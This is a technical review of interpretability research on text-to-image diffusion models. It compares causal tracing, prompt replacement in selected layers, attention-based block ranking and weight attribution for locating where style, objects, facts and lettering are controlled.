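The researchers built the prompts from templates. For objects, they combined 24 things with seven places, as in "a photo of a vase in a kitchen", which gave 168 prompts. For colour, they paired the 80 objects from the 560 style prompts with seven colours, which gave another 560. A further 56 prompts described animals eating, running, sitting or sprinting. Making one restored picture per layer and prompt produces 94,080 pictures for the U-Net alone, far too many for people to judge.

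### From CLIP scores to causal layers

The CLIP score therefore takes the place of the probability in GPT. If $S(x, c)$ is the score of picture $x$ for caption $c$, the average indirect effect (AIE) of layer $\ell$ is

$$\text{AIE}_\ell = \text{mean over captions of } \big[S(x_\ell, c) - S(x_{\text{corrupted}}, c)\big]$$

where $x_\ell$ is the picture from the run with layer $\ell$ restored. The corrupted picture is the same whichever layer is restored afterwards, so subtracting its score lowers the result for every layer by the same amount. The order of the layers stays the same without the subtraction, which is why Basu and colleagues could rank them by $S(x_\ell, c)$ alone.

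The scores in this example are invented:

| Run | CLIP score | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.31 | – |
| Noise on "Van Gogh" | 0.22 | – |
| Noise, layer A restored | 0.29 | +0.07 |
| Noise, layer B restored | 0.23 | +0.01 |
| Noise, layer C restored | 0.20 | −0.02 |

The noise lowers the score by 0.09, and restoring layer A recovers 0.07 of that, or 78%. Restoring layer C makes the picture fit the caption even less well. One version of the paper defines the effect as an absolute difference, which would rank layer C above layer B. In the conference version, Basu and colleagues use the signed difference, and only that definition ranks the layers in the same order as the raw scores.

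Deciding which of the ranked layers count as causal requires a threshold. The scores of faithful and unfaithful pictures differed only slightly, so Basu and colleagues based the threshold on human judgments. They accepted a layer only if its pictures passed for all ten sample prompts of an attribute, then used the lowest average score among the accepted layers as the threshold. If the accepted layers in the invented example had averages of 0.30, 0.28 and 0.27, the threshold would be 0.27 and only layer A would count as causal.

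This procedure turns a continuous score into a yes-or-no label, causal or non-causal. A layer just below the threshold counts as non-causal even if its images look much like those of a layer just above it. Each threshold is based on ten prompts, so the exact list of causal layers is less reliable than a large difference in score between two layers.

### Spread-out layers in the U-Net

Basu and colleagues found causal layers throughout the U-Net, most densely in the half that enlarges the image features. The layers also differed by attribute. The first self-attention layer restored style but not objects, colour or action, and the cross-attention layer in the middle of the network restored action but none of the others. These are some of their examples:

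| Attribute | Layer that restored it | Layer that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | A convolutional block in the second stage | The first cross-attention layer |
| Style | The first self-attention layer | The last cross-attention layer before the middle |
| Colour | A feed-forward layer in the second stage | The feed-forward layer in the middle |
| Action | The cross-attention layer in the middle | The last cross-attention layer before the middle |

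In *Interpretable Generative AI*, a talk on this research, Basu says the convolutional block in the table was active for every attribute, not just one.

The first self-attention layer, where restoring clean activations recovers the style, comes before every cross-attention layer, so at the first denoising step its input does not depend on the prompt. If all runs start from the same noise, the layer's clean and corrupted activations are identical at that step, and restoring the clean ones changes nothing. They can differ only from the second step on, through the latent, which in the clean run has begun to turn into a Van Gogh. The clean activations that restore the style must therefore carry information about the partly formed image, whatever the layer's weights store.

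The same concern applies to the other layers. Basu's slides describe saving the activations during the clean run, so at step 30 each one reflects a latent shaped by 29 clean steps. Copying it into the corrupted run brings in part of the finished composition along with whatever the layer computed from the text. One could separate the two by recomputing the activation at each step from the clean prompt and the corrupted run's latent, so that only the prompt differed.

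Another experiment by Basu and colleagues is consistent with this reading. They replaced the entire text embedding with noise in all the cross-attention layers after the restored layer. Restoring the convolutional block from the table still brought back the objects in the pictures they show, and they concluded that the network can bypass the text if certain activations are in place. The activation holds enough information to produce the object, but the test does not show whether that information came from the text at that step or from the clean latent.

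Copying part of the clean picture doesn't easily explain the differences between attributes. If any copied piece were enough, the first self-attention layer should restore an object as well as it restores a style. Spatial scale may explain the difference. That layer works on a 64 × 64 grid, fine enough for brushwork, while the middle of the network works on an 8 × 8 grid, where a running animal differs from a sitting one mainly in its overall shape. Basu and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it would account for the pattern without assuming that each layer stores a particular kind of knowledge.

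The concentration in the enlarging half may also have a simpler cause. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain that an activation from a clean run reflects clean versions of everything before it. Restoring a later U-Net layer can therefore also restore contributions from many earlier layers, which gives later layers an advantage in the results. This advantage is limited because the skip connections can carry corrupted content around the restored layer.

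### One state in the text encoder

Basu and colleagues found only one causal state in the text encoder: the first self-attention layer at the last token of the subject. It was the same for objects, style, colour and action. Basu's slides give an example with the prompt "photo of a bottle in a room", in which adding noise to "bottle" removed the bottle from the picture. Restoring the first self-attention layer at "bottle" brought the bottle back, but restoring that layer at "room" or at any of the first three tokens did not. Restoring the ninth self-attention layer did not bring it back at any token shown in the slides.

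The result also held for Stable Diffusion 2.1, which uses a larger CLIP encoder. Basu and colleagues took this to mean that knowledge about visual attributes is concentrated in the encoder's first layer. They contrasted the result with GPT, where the causal states are in the middle MLP layers.

But the design favours an early layer. Of the encoder's 77 positions, 72 come after "bottle", and each of them can take in information from "bottle" in every block. If researchers repair "bottle" at the first attention layer, the later positions have been exposed to the damaged vector once and can take in the repaired one in the 11 remaining blocks. If they repair it at the ninth, the later positions have been exposed to the damaged vector nine times, and only three blocks remain. The U-Net then receives one repaired vector and up to 72 that the noise may still affect.

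The residual stream adds to the problem. If we copy in only the attention layer's own output, the stream at "bottle" still contains the noised embedding and everything the earlier blocks computed from it. The copied output has little to outweigh in the first block, but in the ninth it has to outweigh the results of eight damaged blocks.

Late repairs can succeed in GPT because it predicts the city from the last position of the sentence. Meng and colleagues proposed that attention copies information about the subject to that position only in high layers, so a repair in layer 15 of 48 would still come before the copying. In Stable Diffusion, the U-Net takes in all 77 of CLIP's text vectors, and the ones after "bottle" can absorb information about it from CLIP's first block on. The contrast between CLIP and GPT may therefore reflect when other tokens take in the subject, rather than where either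 network stores its knowledge.

*Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), a study of language models, describes a procedure that could separate these possibilities. It restores the positions of altered and unaltered words separately at each layer. In CLIP, this would mean restoring either "bottle" alone or all the positions after it. If restoring only the later positions brought the bottle back from the second block on, the word's content would have already spread by then, and the failure to bring it back by restoring "bottle" in deeper layers would be weak evidence about where that content is stored.

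Early attention can also have a strong effect in language models that has little to do with recalling facts. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) reports such an effect at the last subject token in GPT-J and attributes it to the model assembling a name from several tokens. When the researchers froze attention in its corrupted state, the causal effects of the other activations at that token barely changed, which suggests that attention did not mediate the recall. Basu and colleagues report no such test for CLIP. Many of their subjects are single words, such as "bottle", with no name to assemble, so the early effect for those words more likely comes from restoring activations so soon after the corruption.

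The paper's best evidence that the first self-attention layer matters in its own right is that changing its weights altered the pictures as intended, while the same kind of change to the other self-attention layers did not.

### What the noise does

A word embedding with a large amount of random noise added matches no word in the encoder's vocabulary, so the corrupted run uses inputs that never occurred in training. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared adding noise with replacing the key word with a related one, such as "the Colosseum" for "the Eiffel Tower". They built 145 pairs of prompts to test factual recall in GPT-2 XL. With noise, the effect of restoring MLP layers peaked clearly around layer 16. Across their settings, the peak with noise was two to five times as high as the peak with replaced words.

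They also found signs of disruption inside the smaller GPT-2. Given "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", the attention heads that copy the right name placed 58% of their attention on "Mary". When the researchers replaced the second "John" with "Mary", these heads worked the same way with the names switched. When they added noise to the second "John" instead, the heads split their attention between the two names, with 26% on one and 21% on the other. Restoring the heads that normally steer them fully recovered the model's preference for the right name after a replacement, but only about half of it after noise.

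Zhang and Nanda don't conclude that the results from noise are illusory. In some arithmetic tasks, replacement gave sharper peaks than noise, and Meng and colleagues report that their traces were robust to different noise settings. But Heimersheim and Nanda note that with slightly less noise, a language model may still be able to give the right answer, leaving nothing to restore.

In Stable Diffusion, a layer may appear causal because its clean output protects later layers from unusual input, even if it doesn't carry the style. Researchers could avoid this by replacing "Van Gogh" with another painter's name instead of adding noise, then scoring each picture by how much better it matches one name than the other. That test would answer a narrower question because, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out, restoration finds only components that deal with the difference between the two prompts. Replacing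 Van Gogh with Monet would reveal layers that distinguish the two painters but could miss those that make a picture look like a painting at all. Noise removes both kinds of information at once, so its results don't separate them.

### Layers that need or duplicate each other

When two layers carry copies of the same content, both look causal in a restoration test, even though the network would work without either one. Heimersheim and Nanda also describe circuits that need two components together. If the style appears only when layers A and B both carry it, restoring just one has no effect, so causal tracing misses both.

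The reverse experiment, which inserts corrupted activations into a clean run, has the opposite weakness. It detects layers that are needed together but misses those that can replace each other. Language models contain attention heads that become active when another head fails, and Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which this backup compensated for about 70% of the loss. Basu and colleagues only restored clean activations in a corrupted run, so their list of U-Net layers may include many that duplicate each other. The finding that causal layers are spread out could mean that the network stores knowledge in many separate places, or that it carries the same content through many layers.

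Basu and colleagues write in their introduction that cross-attention layers are not causally important, although their own results include one that restored action. This is the paper's most surprising claim, because text can enter the U-Net only through cross-attention. A possible explanation is that some layers work only in combination. *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* (2026) summarises research on U-Nets as showing that cross-attention brings in the meaning of the prompt, while self-attention deals more with spatial layout.

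Both accounts can fit the data. Restoring one of the 16 cross-attention layers leaves the other 15 delivering the damaged text at every step. A convolutional block deeper in the network receives the latent and what several cross-attention layers have added, so restoring that block alone can bring back much more. On this reading, the low scores of cross-attention layers show that no single layer is enough, but the layers may still matter as a group.

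Restoring several layers at once would help to test this. Studies of language models often do so. For example, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) restores five neighbouring MLP layers by default and ten in one of its examples. But the result then describes the group, not any one layer in it. Zhang and Nanda found that restoring a group usually gave a peak at least 20% higher than the sum of its layers' individual effects. They recommend starting with single layers, as Basu and colleagues did, and moving to groups only when the single-layer effects are small, which they mostly were for cross-attention in Stable Diffusion.

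*FairFlow* (2026) applies causal tracing to diffusion transformers to find where stereotypes form. However, *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2024) reports that causal tracing failed to pinpoint knowledge in Stable Diffusion XL and DeepFloyd.

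## Which layers change the picture when they alone receive a different prompt?

Causal tracing gave clear results for Stable Diffusion v1 but worked poorly when Basu, Rezaei and colleagues repeated the experiment on newer models in *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*. In Stable Diffusion XL, a larger successor to v1, only about 5% of the U-Net's layers could restore the content of a damaged prompt. In DeepFloyd, which uses T5 instead of CLIP as its text encoder, no U-Net layer had a strong effect.

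The text encoders of these two models also lacked the single causal state found in Stable Diffusion v1. Basu, Rezaei and colleagues concluded that such a state appears only when a model uses a CLIP encoder on its own. Stable Diffusion XL combines two CLIP encoders, so if a word is repaired in one, the other may still output damaged vectors. In T5, tokens attend in both directions, so noise on "bottle" also reaches the words before it. In both cases the damage can bypass the repaired state, so the lack of a single causal state doesn't mean that these encoders represent a bottle in a more scattered way.

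Basu, Rezaei and colleagues wanted to edit the model, and the causal layers were awkward to edit even though they made up only 5% of the total. If several layers can each restore an object, an editor has to change all of them. Many of these layers also contain nonlinear functions, which rule out a simple formula for the new weights.

### A second prompt for a few layers

A U-Net normally sends the same text vectors $c$ to all its cross-attention layers. LocoGen instead sends the vectors $c'$ of a second prompt to a few neighbouring layers at every denoising step, while the other layers still receive $c$. It copies nothing from one run to another. Suppose the main prompt is "a house in the style of Van Gogh" and the second is "a painting". If the house remains but the brushstrokes disappear, the artist's name had its effect through those few layers.

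The idea of giving different layers different prompts predates LocoGen, which added a systematic search for the layers that control an attribute. *InstantStyle* (2024) credits a method called P+ with showing that the cross-attention layers of a U-Net respond differently to style and content. It also cites B-LoRA, which separated an image's style from its content by training extra weights in only two blocks.

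With $M$ cross-attention layers and a window of $m$ neighbours, the search has $M-m+1$ windows to try. Stable Diffusion XL has 70 cross-attention layers, so a window of three can start in 68 places. Without the restriction to neighbours, there would be

$$\binom{70}{3} = 54{,}740$$

sets of three layers, and each would need a picture for every test prompt. The shortcut fails if two distant layers can each supply the attribute, because every small window then leaves one of them intact.

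For styles and objects, the search selects the window whose pictures have the lowest average CLIP score with the original prompt. The second prompts for objects named something more general or different, such as "robot" for R2-D2 and "dog" for a cat. For facts, the search instead selects the window with the highest score with the second prompt. If the main prompt is "the president of the United States" and the second is "Joe Biden", the best window is the one whose pictures look most like Biden. A weakness of the style score is that it compares the picture with the whole prompt, so a window that spoiled the house would also lower the score, even if the brushstrokes remained.

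Basu, Rezaei and colleagues chose the smallest window of layers whose average score met a threshold. In Stable Diffusion v1.5, the score for style stopped falling once the window reached two layers, so they used two. For the other models, they searched for a suitable size among windows that covered about the same share of the layers.

### Locations in five models

The table lists the first layer of each window. OpenJourney is a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on images from Midjourney, a commercial image generator.

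| Model | Cross-attention layers | Style | Objects | Facts | Window size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.5 | 16 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| OpenJourney | 16 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 16 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 3 (or 2 for style) |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 70 | 45 | 15 | 45 | 3 for style, 5 for objects, 3 or 5 for facts |
| DeepFloyd | 22 | 12 (Van Gogh), 16 (Monet) | – | 6 (British monarch), 12 (US president) | 3 |

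Some window sizes are uncertain because the paper is inconsistent. For style in Stable Diffusion 2.1, the main text gives two layers, but a figure caption and the appendix give three. For facts in Stable Diffusion XL, the text gives three and the caption five. The paper reports the same starting layers throughout, so they are more reliable than the sizes.

The numbering is also ambiguous. One appendix lists each layer's key and value matrices as separate entries, starting from 0, so entry 8 belongs to the fifth cross-attention layer of Stable Diffusion v1.5. Elsewhere, the paper counts nine layers from layer 8 to the end of the 16, which works only if the count starts at 1 and treats each key and value pair as one layer. On that reading, the style window covers the first two cross-attention layers in the enlarging half of the U-Net, and the window for objects and facts covers the last one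 in the shrinking half and the one in the middle.

Basu, Rezaei and colleagues suggest that these locations depend more on the architecture than on the training data, because OpenJourney has the same ones as Stable Diffusion v1.5. But OpenJourney started from trained Stable Diffusion weights, and modest fine-tuning may have left the locations unchanged. Stable Diffusion 2.1 is a better test because it has a similar U-Net but a different text encoder. Its style window starts at the same layer as in v1.5, but its windows for objects and facts are in different places.

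In DeepFloyd, the layers that respond to a different prompt depend on the prompt itself as well as the kind of content. Van Gogh's style responds at layer 12 and Monet's at layer 16. Averaging over many prompts could therefore select a window of layers that suits few of them, and the model may have no single style layer.

Five people checked the method on 132 pairs of pictures from the other four models, rating the change from 1 (none) to 5 (complete). The paper reports that they verified the effect in 92.58% of cases, but this figure includes every rating above 1. Full ratings were much less common for style than for facts:

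| Attribute | Rated 2 or higher | Rated 4 or higher | Rated 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 90% | 38% | 14% |
| Objects | 92% | 62% | 39% |
| Facts | 100% | 87% | 59% |

Replacing the prompt in a few layers therefore usually weakened a style without removing it. The remaining style could come from the layers that still received the artist's name, or from the second prompt, since "a painting" allows some visible brushwork.

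### Why restoration missed cross-attention

Basu and colleagues had concluded from causal tracing that cross-attention was mostly unimportant, yet LocoGen changed the picture by changing the prompt in two to five cross-attention layers. In Heimersheim and Nanda's terms, causal tracing tests whether a layer is sufficient, while LocoGen tests whether a few layers are necessary. LocoGen keeps the right prompt in most of the model and tests whether the picture still matches it when a few layers don't receive it.

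In Stable Diffusion v1, a restored cross-attention layer must counteract 15 others that still receive the damaged prompt. In LocoGen, the 14 layers outside the window receive a normal prompt that names the artist. If the artist's style still fades, giving the name to those 14 layers was not enough to produce it fully.

Removing the style in Stable Diffusion v1.5 takes a window of two layers, which suggests that the two can partly substitute for each other. If the style required both, replacing either one would have removed it. Each layer seems to contribute enough to preserve some style in an otherwise normal run, but too little to restore it when the other 15 layers deliver noise.

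Unlike causal tracing, LocoGen also cannot bring in part of another picture. Each selected layer computes its output from the second prompt and the current latent, so the change must come from the text given to those layers.

### How direct is the effect?

Basu, Rezaei and colleagues say LocoGen measures the direct effect of the selected layers, whereas causal tracing measures indirect effects. In Pearl's sense, a direct effect excludes everything that works through mediators, but LocoGen's measurement includes many of these mediated effects. The altered output changes what every later layer computes in the same step. The step then produces a different latent, which changes the input of all the layers at the next step, including those that still receive the original prompt.

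LocoGen measures something closer to the total effect of changing the text at those layers. It would select layer 8, for instance, whether the layer produced Van Gogh's brushstrokes by itself or supplied only a rough signal for "Van Gogh" that later convolutional blocks turned into brushstrokes. An experimenter could separate these cases with path patching, which *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes as extending activation patching to individual connections between components. For example, the experimenter could send the altered output of layer 8 only to the end of the network, while the layers in between received the original.

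Even without the word "direct", the finding shows where the name has to enter the U-Net, which is useful to anyone who wants to change how the model responds to that name.

### Ranking the blocks of a diffusion transformer

Trying every window takes a lot of compute in a large transformer. In *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025) used attention to choose the blocks, then replaced the prompt as a check. They tested PixArt-α (28 blocks), FLUX (57 blocks) and SANA (10 blocks), which uses a small language model as its text encoder.

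Their ranking rests on the attention contribution of text token $j$ to image token $i$:

$$\text{cont}_{i,j} = \Big\lVert \sum_{h=1}^{H} \alpha^{h}_{ij}\, v^{h}_{j} W^{h}_{O} \Big\rVert$$

Here $\alpha^h_{ij}$ is the attention weight in head $h$, $v^h_j$ is the token's value vector, and $W^h_O$ is the part of the layer's final linear map that applies to that head. Like the measure Kobayashi and colleagues proposed for language models, this measure uses the length of the vector the token contributes instead of the attention weight alone. It also sums the heads' contributions before taking the length, so they can cancel each other. If one head contributes the vector (1, 0) and another (−0.8, 0), the total has length 0.2, even if both heads have large attention weights.

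Zarei and colleagues averaged this quantity over all image tokens, and then over prompts and starting noises, to get one score per block. The formula leaves out the learned gate that some transformer blocks apply to the output of attention, so a block could have a high score but add little to the image.

The dataset has 1,279 targets in six categories. Each target has prompts that mention it and matching neutral prompts that don't. For example, "The Batman walking through a desert" is paired with "a character walking through a desert".

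| Category | Targets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Artistic styles | 1,108 | Van Gogh |
| Sensitive content | 50 | Nudity or violence |
| Animals | 40 | A black panther |
| Copyrighted characters | 31 | Batman |
| Celebrities | 30 | Albert Einstein |
| Places | 20 | The Eiffel Tower |

Zarei and colleagues ranked the blocks on one set of prompts and tested them on another. In the test, the $K$ highest-ranked blocks received the neutral prompt and the rest received the original. They then measured whether the target was still in the picture, using CLIP, LLaVA (a vision-language model that answered questions about the picture) and CSD (a measure of artistic style).

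The three models distributed content differently. In SANA, the highest-ranked blocks were concentrated in a narrow part of the network, while in PixArt-α they were more spread out, though some blocks repeatedly ranked high. In FLUX, characters, places and celebrities disappeared more easily than animals did. Giving just two of its 57 blocks the neutral prompt noticeably lowered the CLIP score for copyrighted characters. Animals may be harder to remove because many words and contexts can suggest them, while Batman depends on one name, but the experiment did not test this.

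The number of blocks that mattered also varied by artist. In PixArt-α, replacing the prompt in four blocks was enough to remove the recognisable style of about 80% of the artists. Picasso's style typically took six to eight blocks, and Van Gogh's about 12. Zarei and colleagues grouped artists by the number of blocks needed and used the language model GPT-4o to look for what the groups had in common. Its output linked abstract, simple styles to fewer blocks and detailed, textured ones to more. The researchers' example pictures fit this pattern, but GPT-4o worked from lists of artists' names rather than independent descriptions of the paintings.

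For styles in PixArt-α, the six highest-ranked blocks had about 85% of the effect of the best window of six neighbouring blocks, which was found by exhaustive search. The ranking needed roughly 1/28 of the computation. The top-ranked blocks lowered the CLIP score by 0.0194 and the CSD score by 0.0700, compared with 0.0232 and 0.0812 for the best window. Ranking can select any of 376,740 sets of six blocks, yet the set it selected had less effect than the best of 28 windows. Attention contribution is therefore a good guide to where to intervene, but it does not identify the most influential set.

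The ranking also doesn't determine how many blocks matter. Zarei and colleagues set $K$ to 40% of the blocks when they mapped each model, which is about 11 blocks in PixArt-α and 23 in FLUX. It would be surprising if the target still appeared in the image when so many blocks received a different prompt, so the results for two or four blocks are much stronger evidence of localization. Those results vary with the model and the target.

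### When the text changes from block to block

In PixArt-α and SANA, every block reads the same text, so replacing it in one block doesn't change what the others read. FLUX updates its text vectors from block to block. Zarei and colleagues therefore ran it once with the original prompt and once with a neutral one, then copied the text vectors from the neutral run into the selected blocks of the original run. The copied vectors contain information from the neutral run's image. Unless the experimenter restores the original text vectors after a selected block, later blocks also receive the neutral version. An early block can then seem important because the replacement affects the many blocks after it.

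The summary vector reaches every block of Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX without passing through attention. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) reports that suppressing a concept effectively in these models also required intervening on this path. An experiment that replaces only the text tokens may therefore underestimate how much a set of blocks depends on the prompt.

*TexTailor* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, FLUX.1-dev and Qwen-Image one block at a time, by removing the block, setting its text vectors to zero or doubling them. The 633 prompts covered colours, shapes and spatial relations, and a vision-language model answered questions about the resulting pictures. Much the same blocks affected all three attributes, whereas LocoGen had found separate locations for style and objects in U-Nets.

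Removing one of the first few blocks or one of the last did the most damage, while most of the middle blocks could be removed with little effect. Exceptions included block 18 in FLUX, which lies near the boundary between blocks with separate weights and those with shared weights. Setting the text to zero did more harm than removing the whole block, especially in roughly the first 20 blocks. Li, Yang and colleagues inferred that the early blocks render the main content and the later ones add the details.

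The method may exaggerate that difference. Removing a block leaves the text vectors unchanged, so the next block can still use them. Setting the vectors to zero can also remove the prompt from all later blocks, so doing this at block 3 of a 38-block network would affect far more blocks than doing it at block 35. Zeros are also an input the network never received in training. Qwen-Image fits this explanation less well, because zeros in its middle blocks did little harm. Either later blocks recovered the text from elsewhere, or the image tokens already contained what the model needed.

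*Semantic Steering for Controllable Generation* (2026) reaches a different conclusion about MM-DiTs. It finds that early blocks set the overall structure, middle blocks express the core content most clearly, and late blocks refine the surface. But the study was designed to extract a concept vector from the text stream, and the middle blocks may be the best place to do that even if the picture depends more on the text in the early blocks. Anyone who wants to remove a concept needs to know whether a study measured where the concept is easiest to extract or where the text most affects the picture.

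### Layers that determine written words

Lettering in a picture allows a more precise test than style does. If the prompt asks for a sign that says "STOP" and a few layers receive "LOVE" instead, software can read the sign and score each letter. Staniszewski, Cywiński and colleagues used this test to search three models one attention layer at a time in *Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models* (2025).

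In Stable Diffusion XL and DeepFloyd, they could give a layer a second prompt directly, as in LocoGen. That would not work in Stable Diffusion 3, because each layer expects text vectors that the previous layers have processed. So they ran the model with the second prompt, saved the text keys and values at each layer, and inserted one layer's saved keys and values into a run with the first prompt. The image tokens kept their own queries, keys and values. This is a narrower change than overwriting the text vectors. Some of the new word's meaning can still enter the text stream, though, because text tokens also attend to the inserted keys.

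| Model | Attention layers that receive text | Layers that determine the written word | Share of all parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL | 70 | 55, 56 and 57 | 0.61% |
| DeepFloyd | 22 | 17 | 0.21% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 24 | 10 | 0.23% |

In DeepFloyd and Stable Diffusion 3, one layer affected lettering more than any other. The effect was spread across more layers in Stable Diffusion XL, which Staniszewski and colleagues attribute to the model having more layers and being worse at rendering text. The same DeepFloyd layer controlled lettering across many different words, whereas in LocoGen's results, different layers controlled the styles of Van Gogh and Monet. This may be because lettering is a more uniform task than painting in different styles.

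A second experiment tested whether these layers affect only the lettering. Each prompt combined a setting, such as a book cover or a paper letter, with a word to write. The selected layers received a prompt that changed either the word alone or both the word and the setting. The F1 score below combines the share of detected letters that are correct with the share of expected letters that appear. Unrelated words share some letters, so even a word the model was not asked to write scores 0.21 to 0.24.

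| Model | Original word, normal run | New word, after replacing the word | New word, after replacing word and setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| DeepFloyd | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

In the first two models, the new word appeared almost as reliably as the original had. The setting stayed the same even when the prompt given to the selected layers described a different one, as CLIP scores for the two settings confirmed. In Stable Diffusion 3, the intervention was better at removing the old word, whose score fell to 0.27, than at writing the new one. The single layer is therefore important for lettering in that model, but changing its prompt was often not enough to produce a new word on these prompts.

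The figures of less than 1% count only the parameters of the selected layers, which determine which word appears. Other layers are still needed to draw the letters, place them on the sign and match them to the lighting. They can do this for either word, and an experiment that compares two words cannot detect a layer that works the same way for both.

### From layers to smaller components

A layer contains many heads and neurons, and only some of them may carry the content. Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026), in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, ranked 1,375 smaller components in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, including heads and MLPs. They first trained a language model to answer questions about a picture from the diffusion model's activations. For a pair of prompts such as "red door" and "blue door", they used gradients to estimate how much each component moved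 the language model's answer from one colour to the other. They then copied the outputs of the highest-ranked components from one prompt's run into the other's at every denoising step.

| Components replaced | Selected by this method | Selected at random |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 56% | 8% |
| 8 | 65% | 9% |
| 16 | 81% | 9% |
| 32 | 86% | 13% |

The percentages show how often the picture took on the other run's attribute, averaged over five attributes, including the main subject and the door's colour. When a vision-language model ranked the components from a partly denoised picture instead, the rate was only 60% with 32 components. MLPs in the first few blocks, especially the first, ranked highly for every attribute, while the other important components varied by attribute.

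Like causal tracing, this test copies outputs from a run in which a different picture is forming. The MLP in the first block works on image tokens that have come almost straight from the latent, so its output contains much of the other picture. It may therefore influence every attribute more because it transmits that picture than because of how it processes the prompt. Components that affect only one attribute are better evidence of specialised roles.

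Comparing such results is hard when every study uses its own models, prompts and scores. *DreamReader* (Prakash, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) offers a toolkit for localizing content, steering it, connecting models and training sparse autoencoders, with shared settings and measures.

Components can also work against a concept. Nguyen, Phan and Doan (2024), in *Unveiling Concept Attribution in Diffusion Models*, looked for both kinds among the individual weights of Stable Diffusion v1.4. With $J$ as a measure of how well the model generates a concept, they estimated the effect of setting a group of weights $S$ to zero from a single calculation of gradients:

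$$J(w) - J(\tilde w) \approx \sum_{i \in S} w_i \frac{\partial J}{\partial w_i}$$

where $w$ are the original weights and $\tilde w$ the weights after the change. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.2 gets a score of 0.1, so removing it should lower $J$ by about 0.1. A negative score means that removing the weight should raise $J$. The estimate assumes that the effects add up and that $J$ changes in a straight line, which is only approximately true of such a network. Nguyen and colleagues removed random groups of weights 1,000 times and found that the predicted changes correlated well with the real ones.

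When they removed about 0.1% of the weights, those with the highest scores for "parachute", an image classifier recognised a parachute in 2% of the pictures instead of 96%. Removing weights with negative scores had the opposite effect:

| Object | Recognised before | Recognised after removing negative weights |
|---|---|---|
| Cassette player | 7% | 28% |
| Chain saw | 69% | 98% |
| Church | 76% | 94% |
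| Gas pump | 79% | 95% |
| Tench (a fish) | 80% | 93% |

Recognition of the other objects fell by at most four percentage points in these tests. Some weights therefore seem to suppress a concept, and earlier studies using causal tracing and prompt replacement had not looked for them. However, Nguyen and colleagues used different measures to find the positive and negative weights, so the two kinds are not exact opposites. For the positive weights, $J$ was the difference between the model's noise predictions with and without the concept in the prompt, while for the negative ones it was how well the model denoised five real photographs of the object. Removing the negative weights may therefore make the pictures more like those photographs, and easier for the classifier to recognise, without releasing any suppressed knowledge.

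Nguyen and colleagues interpret their results as showing that knowledge is localized, whereas Basu and colleagues had reported that it is distributed. But Nguyen and colleagues' procedure limits how many weights it removes from each row of each linear layer, so the selected weights are scattered through the U-Net. A concept can depend on a tiny share of the weights without being stored in one place. The same weights can also affect more than one concept. Removing Rembrandt's style affected Caravaggio's, and removing the parachute reduced the model's accuracy on the other nine objects from 76% to 69%.

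## Do single attention heads have separate jobs?

Each cross-attention layer in Stable Diffusion v1 contains eight heads. A layer that affects both colour and shape may do so through different heads, and an experiment on the whole layer could not separate the two effects. A head has a separate job if disturbing it changes one kind of content and leaves the rest of the picture unchanged.

### Scoring heads against a list of concepts

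Park and colleagues scored the heads for relevance using words that did not have to appear in the prompt. They had GPT-4o list the 34 concepts and ten example words for each, such as "wood", "metal" and "glass" for material. Of their 2,100 pictures, 1,000 came from prompts that named a class in the ImageNet photograph collection, and the other 1,100 came from more varied prompts.

At every denoising step, their program picks one word at random for each concept, encodes each word separately with CLIP, and computes its key in each head. In head $h$, the 34 words then compete for the queries of the picture in progress:

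$$\tilde M^{(h)} = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q^{(h)}\tilde K^{(h)T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

Here $Q^{(h)}$ holds the image queries and $\tilde K^{(h)}$ the keys of the 34 words. Averaging the weights over all image positions gives one number per concept, and the concept with the highest number receives one vote. The calculation doesn't affect the picture. With 50 steps and 2,100 pictures, each head produces 105,000 votes. The votes for one concept across the 128 heads form its head relevance vector, which the researchers rescale so that its entries add up to 128. A head with a value of 1 therefore has average relevance to the concept.

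Park and colleagues counted votes because the heads' raw scores differ in size. The average score in one head was about eight times that in another. The softmax turns large scores into nearly all-or-nothing weights and small ones into nearly equal weights, so a few heads would have dominated a plain average.

Like an attention map, the method leaves out the value vectors, so it can't show what a head would add to the picture. It also forces a choice among 34 concepts, so a head whose main function isn't listed still produces 105,000 votes for the listed concepts.

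### Weakening heads in order of relevance

In Park and colleagues' copper example, the look of copper disappeared after 11 heads were weakened in one order and after 71 in the other. Their factor of −2 reverses and doubles a head's contribution instead of just removing it.

Suppose that all 128 heads contribute equally to the copper and that their contributions add up. Weakening $k$ heads then leaves $128 - 3k$ units, which reaches zero after about 43 heads. The observed numbers, 11 and 71, are well below and well above 43, so the contributions must be uneven. But if contributions still add up, 11 reversed heads can cancel the rest by supplying a third of the total, so the other 117 heads may still supply two thirds of the copper. Park and colleagues also found that weakening worked well with factors below zero, which fits the idea that many heads contribute unequally to a concept.

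For six concepts, they compared the relevance order with three random orders. For each order, they measured the area between two curves of CLIP scores, one from weakening the heads in that order and one from weakening them in reverse. A larger area means the order separates important heads from unimportant ones more clearly.

| Concept | Relevance order | Range of three random orders |
|---|---|---|
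| Geometric patterns | 14.75 | −3.61 to 4.29 |
| Furniture | 14.42 | −5.48 to 8.38 |
| Image style | 9.46 | −1.89 to 2.20 |
| Animals | 8.13 | −2.91 to 3.02 |
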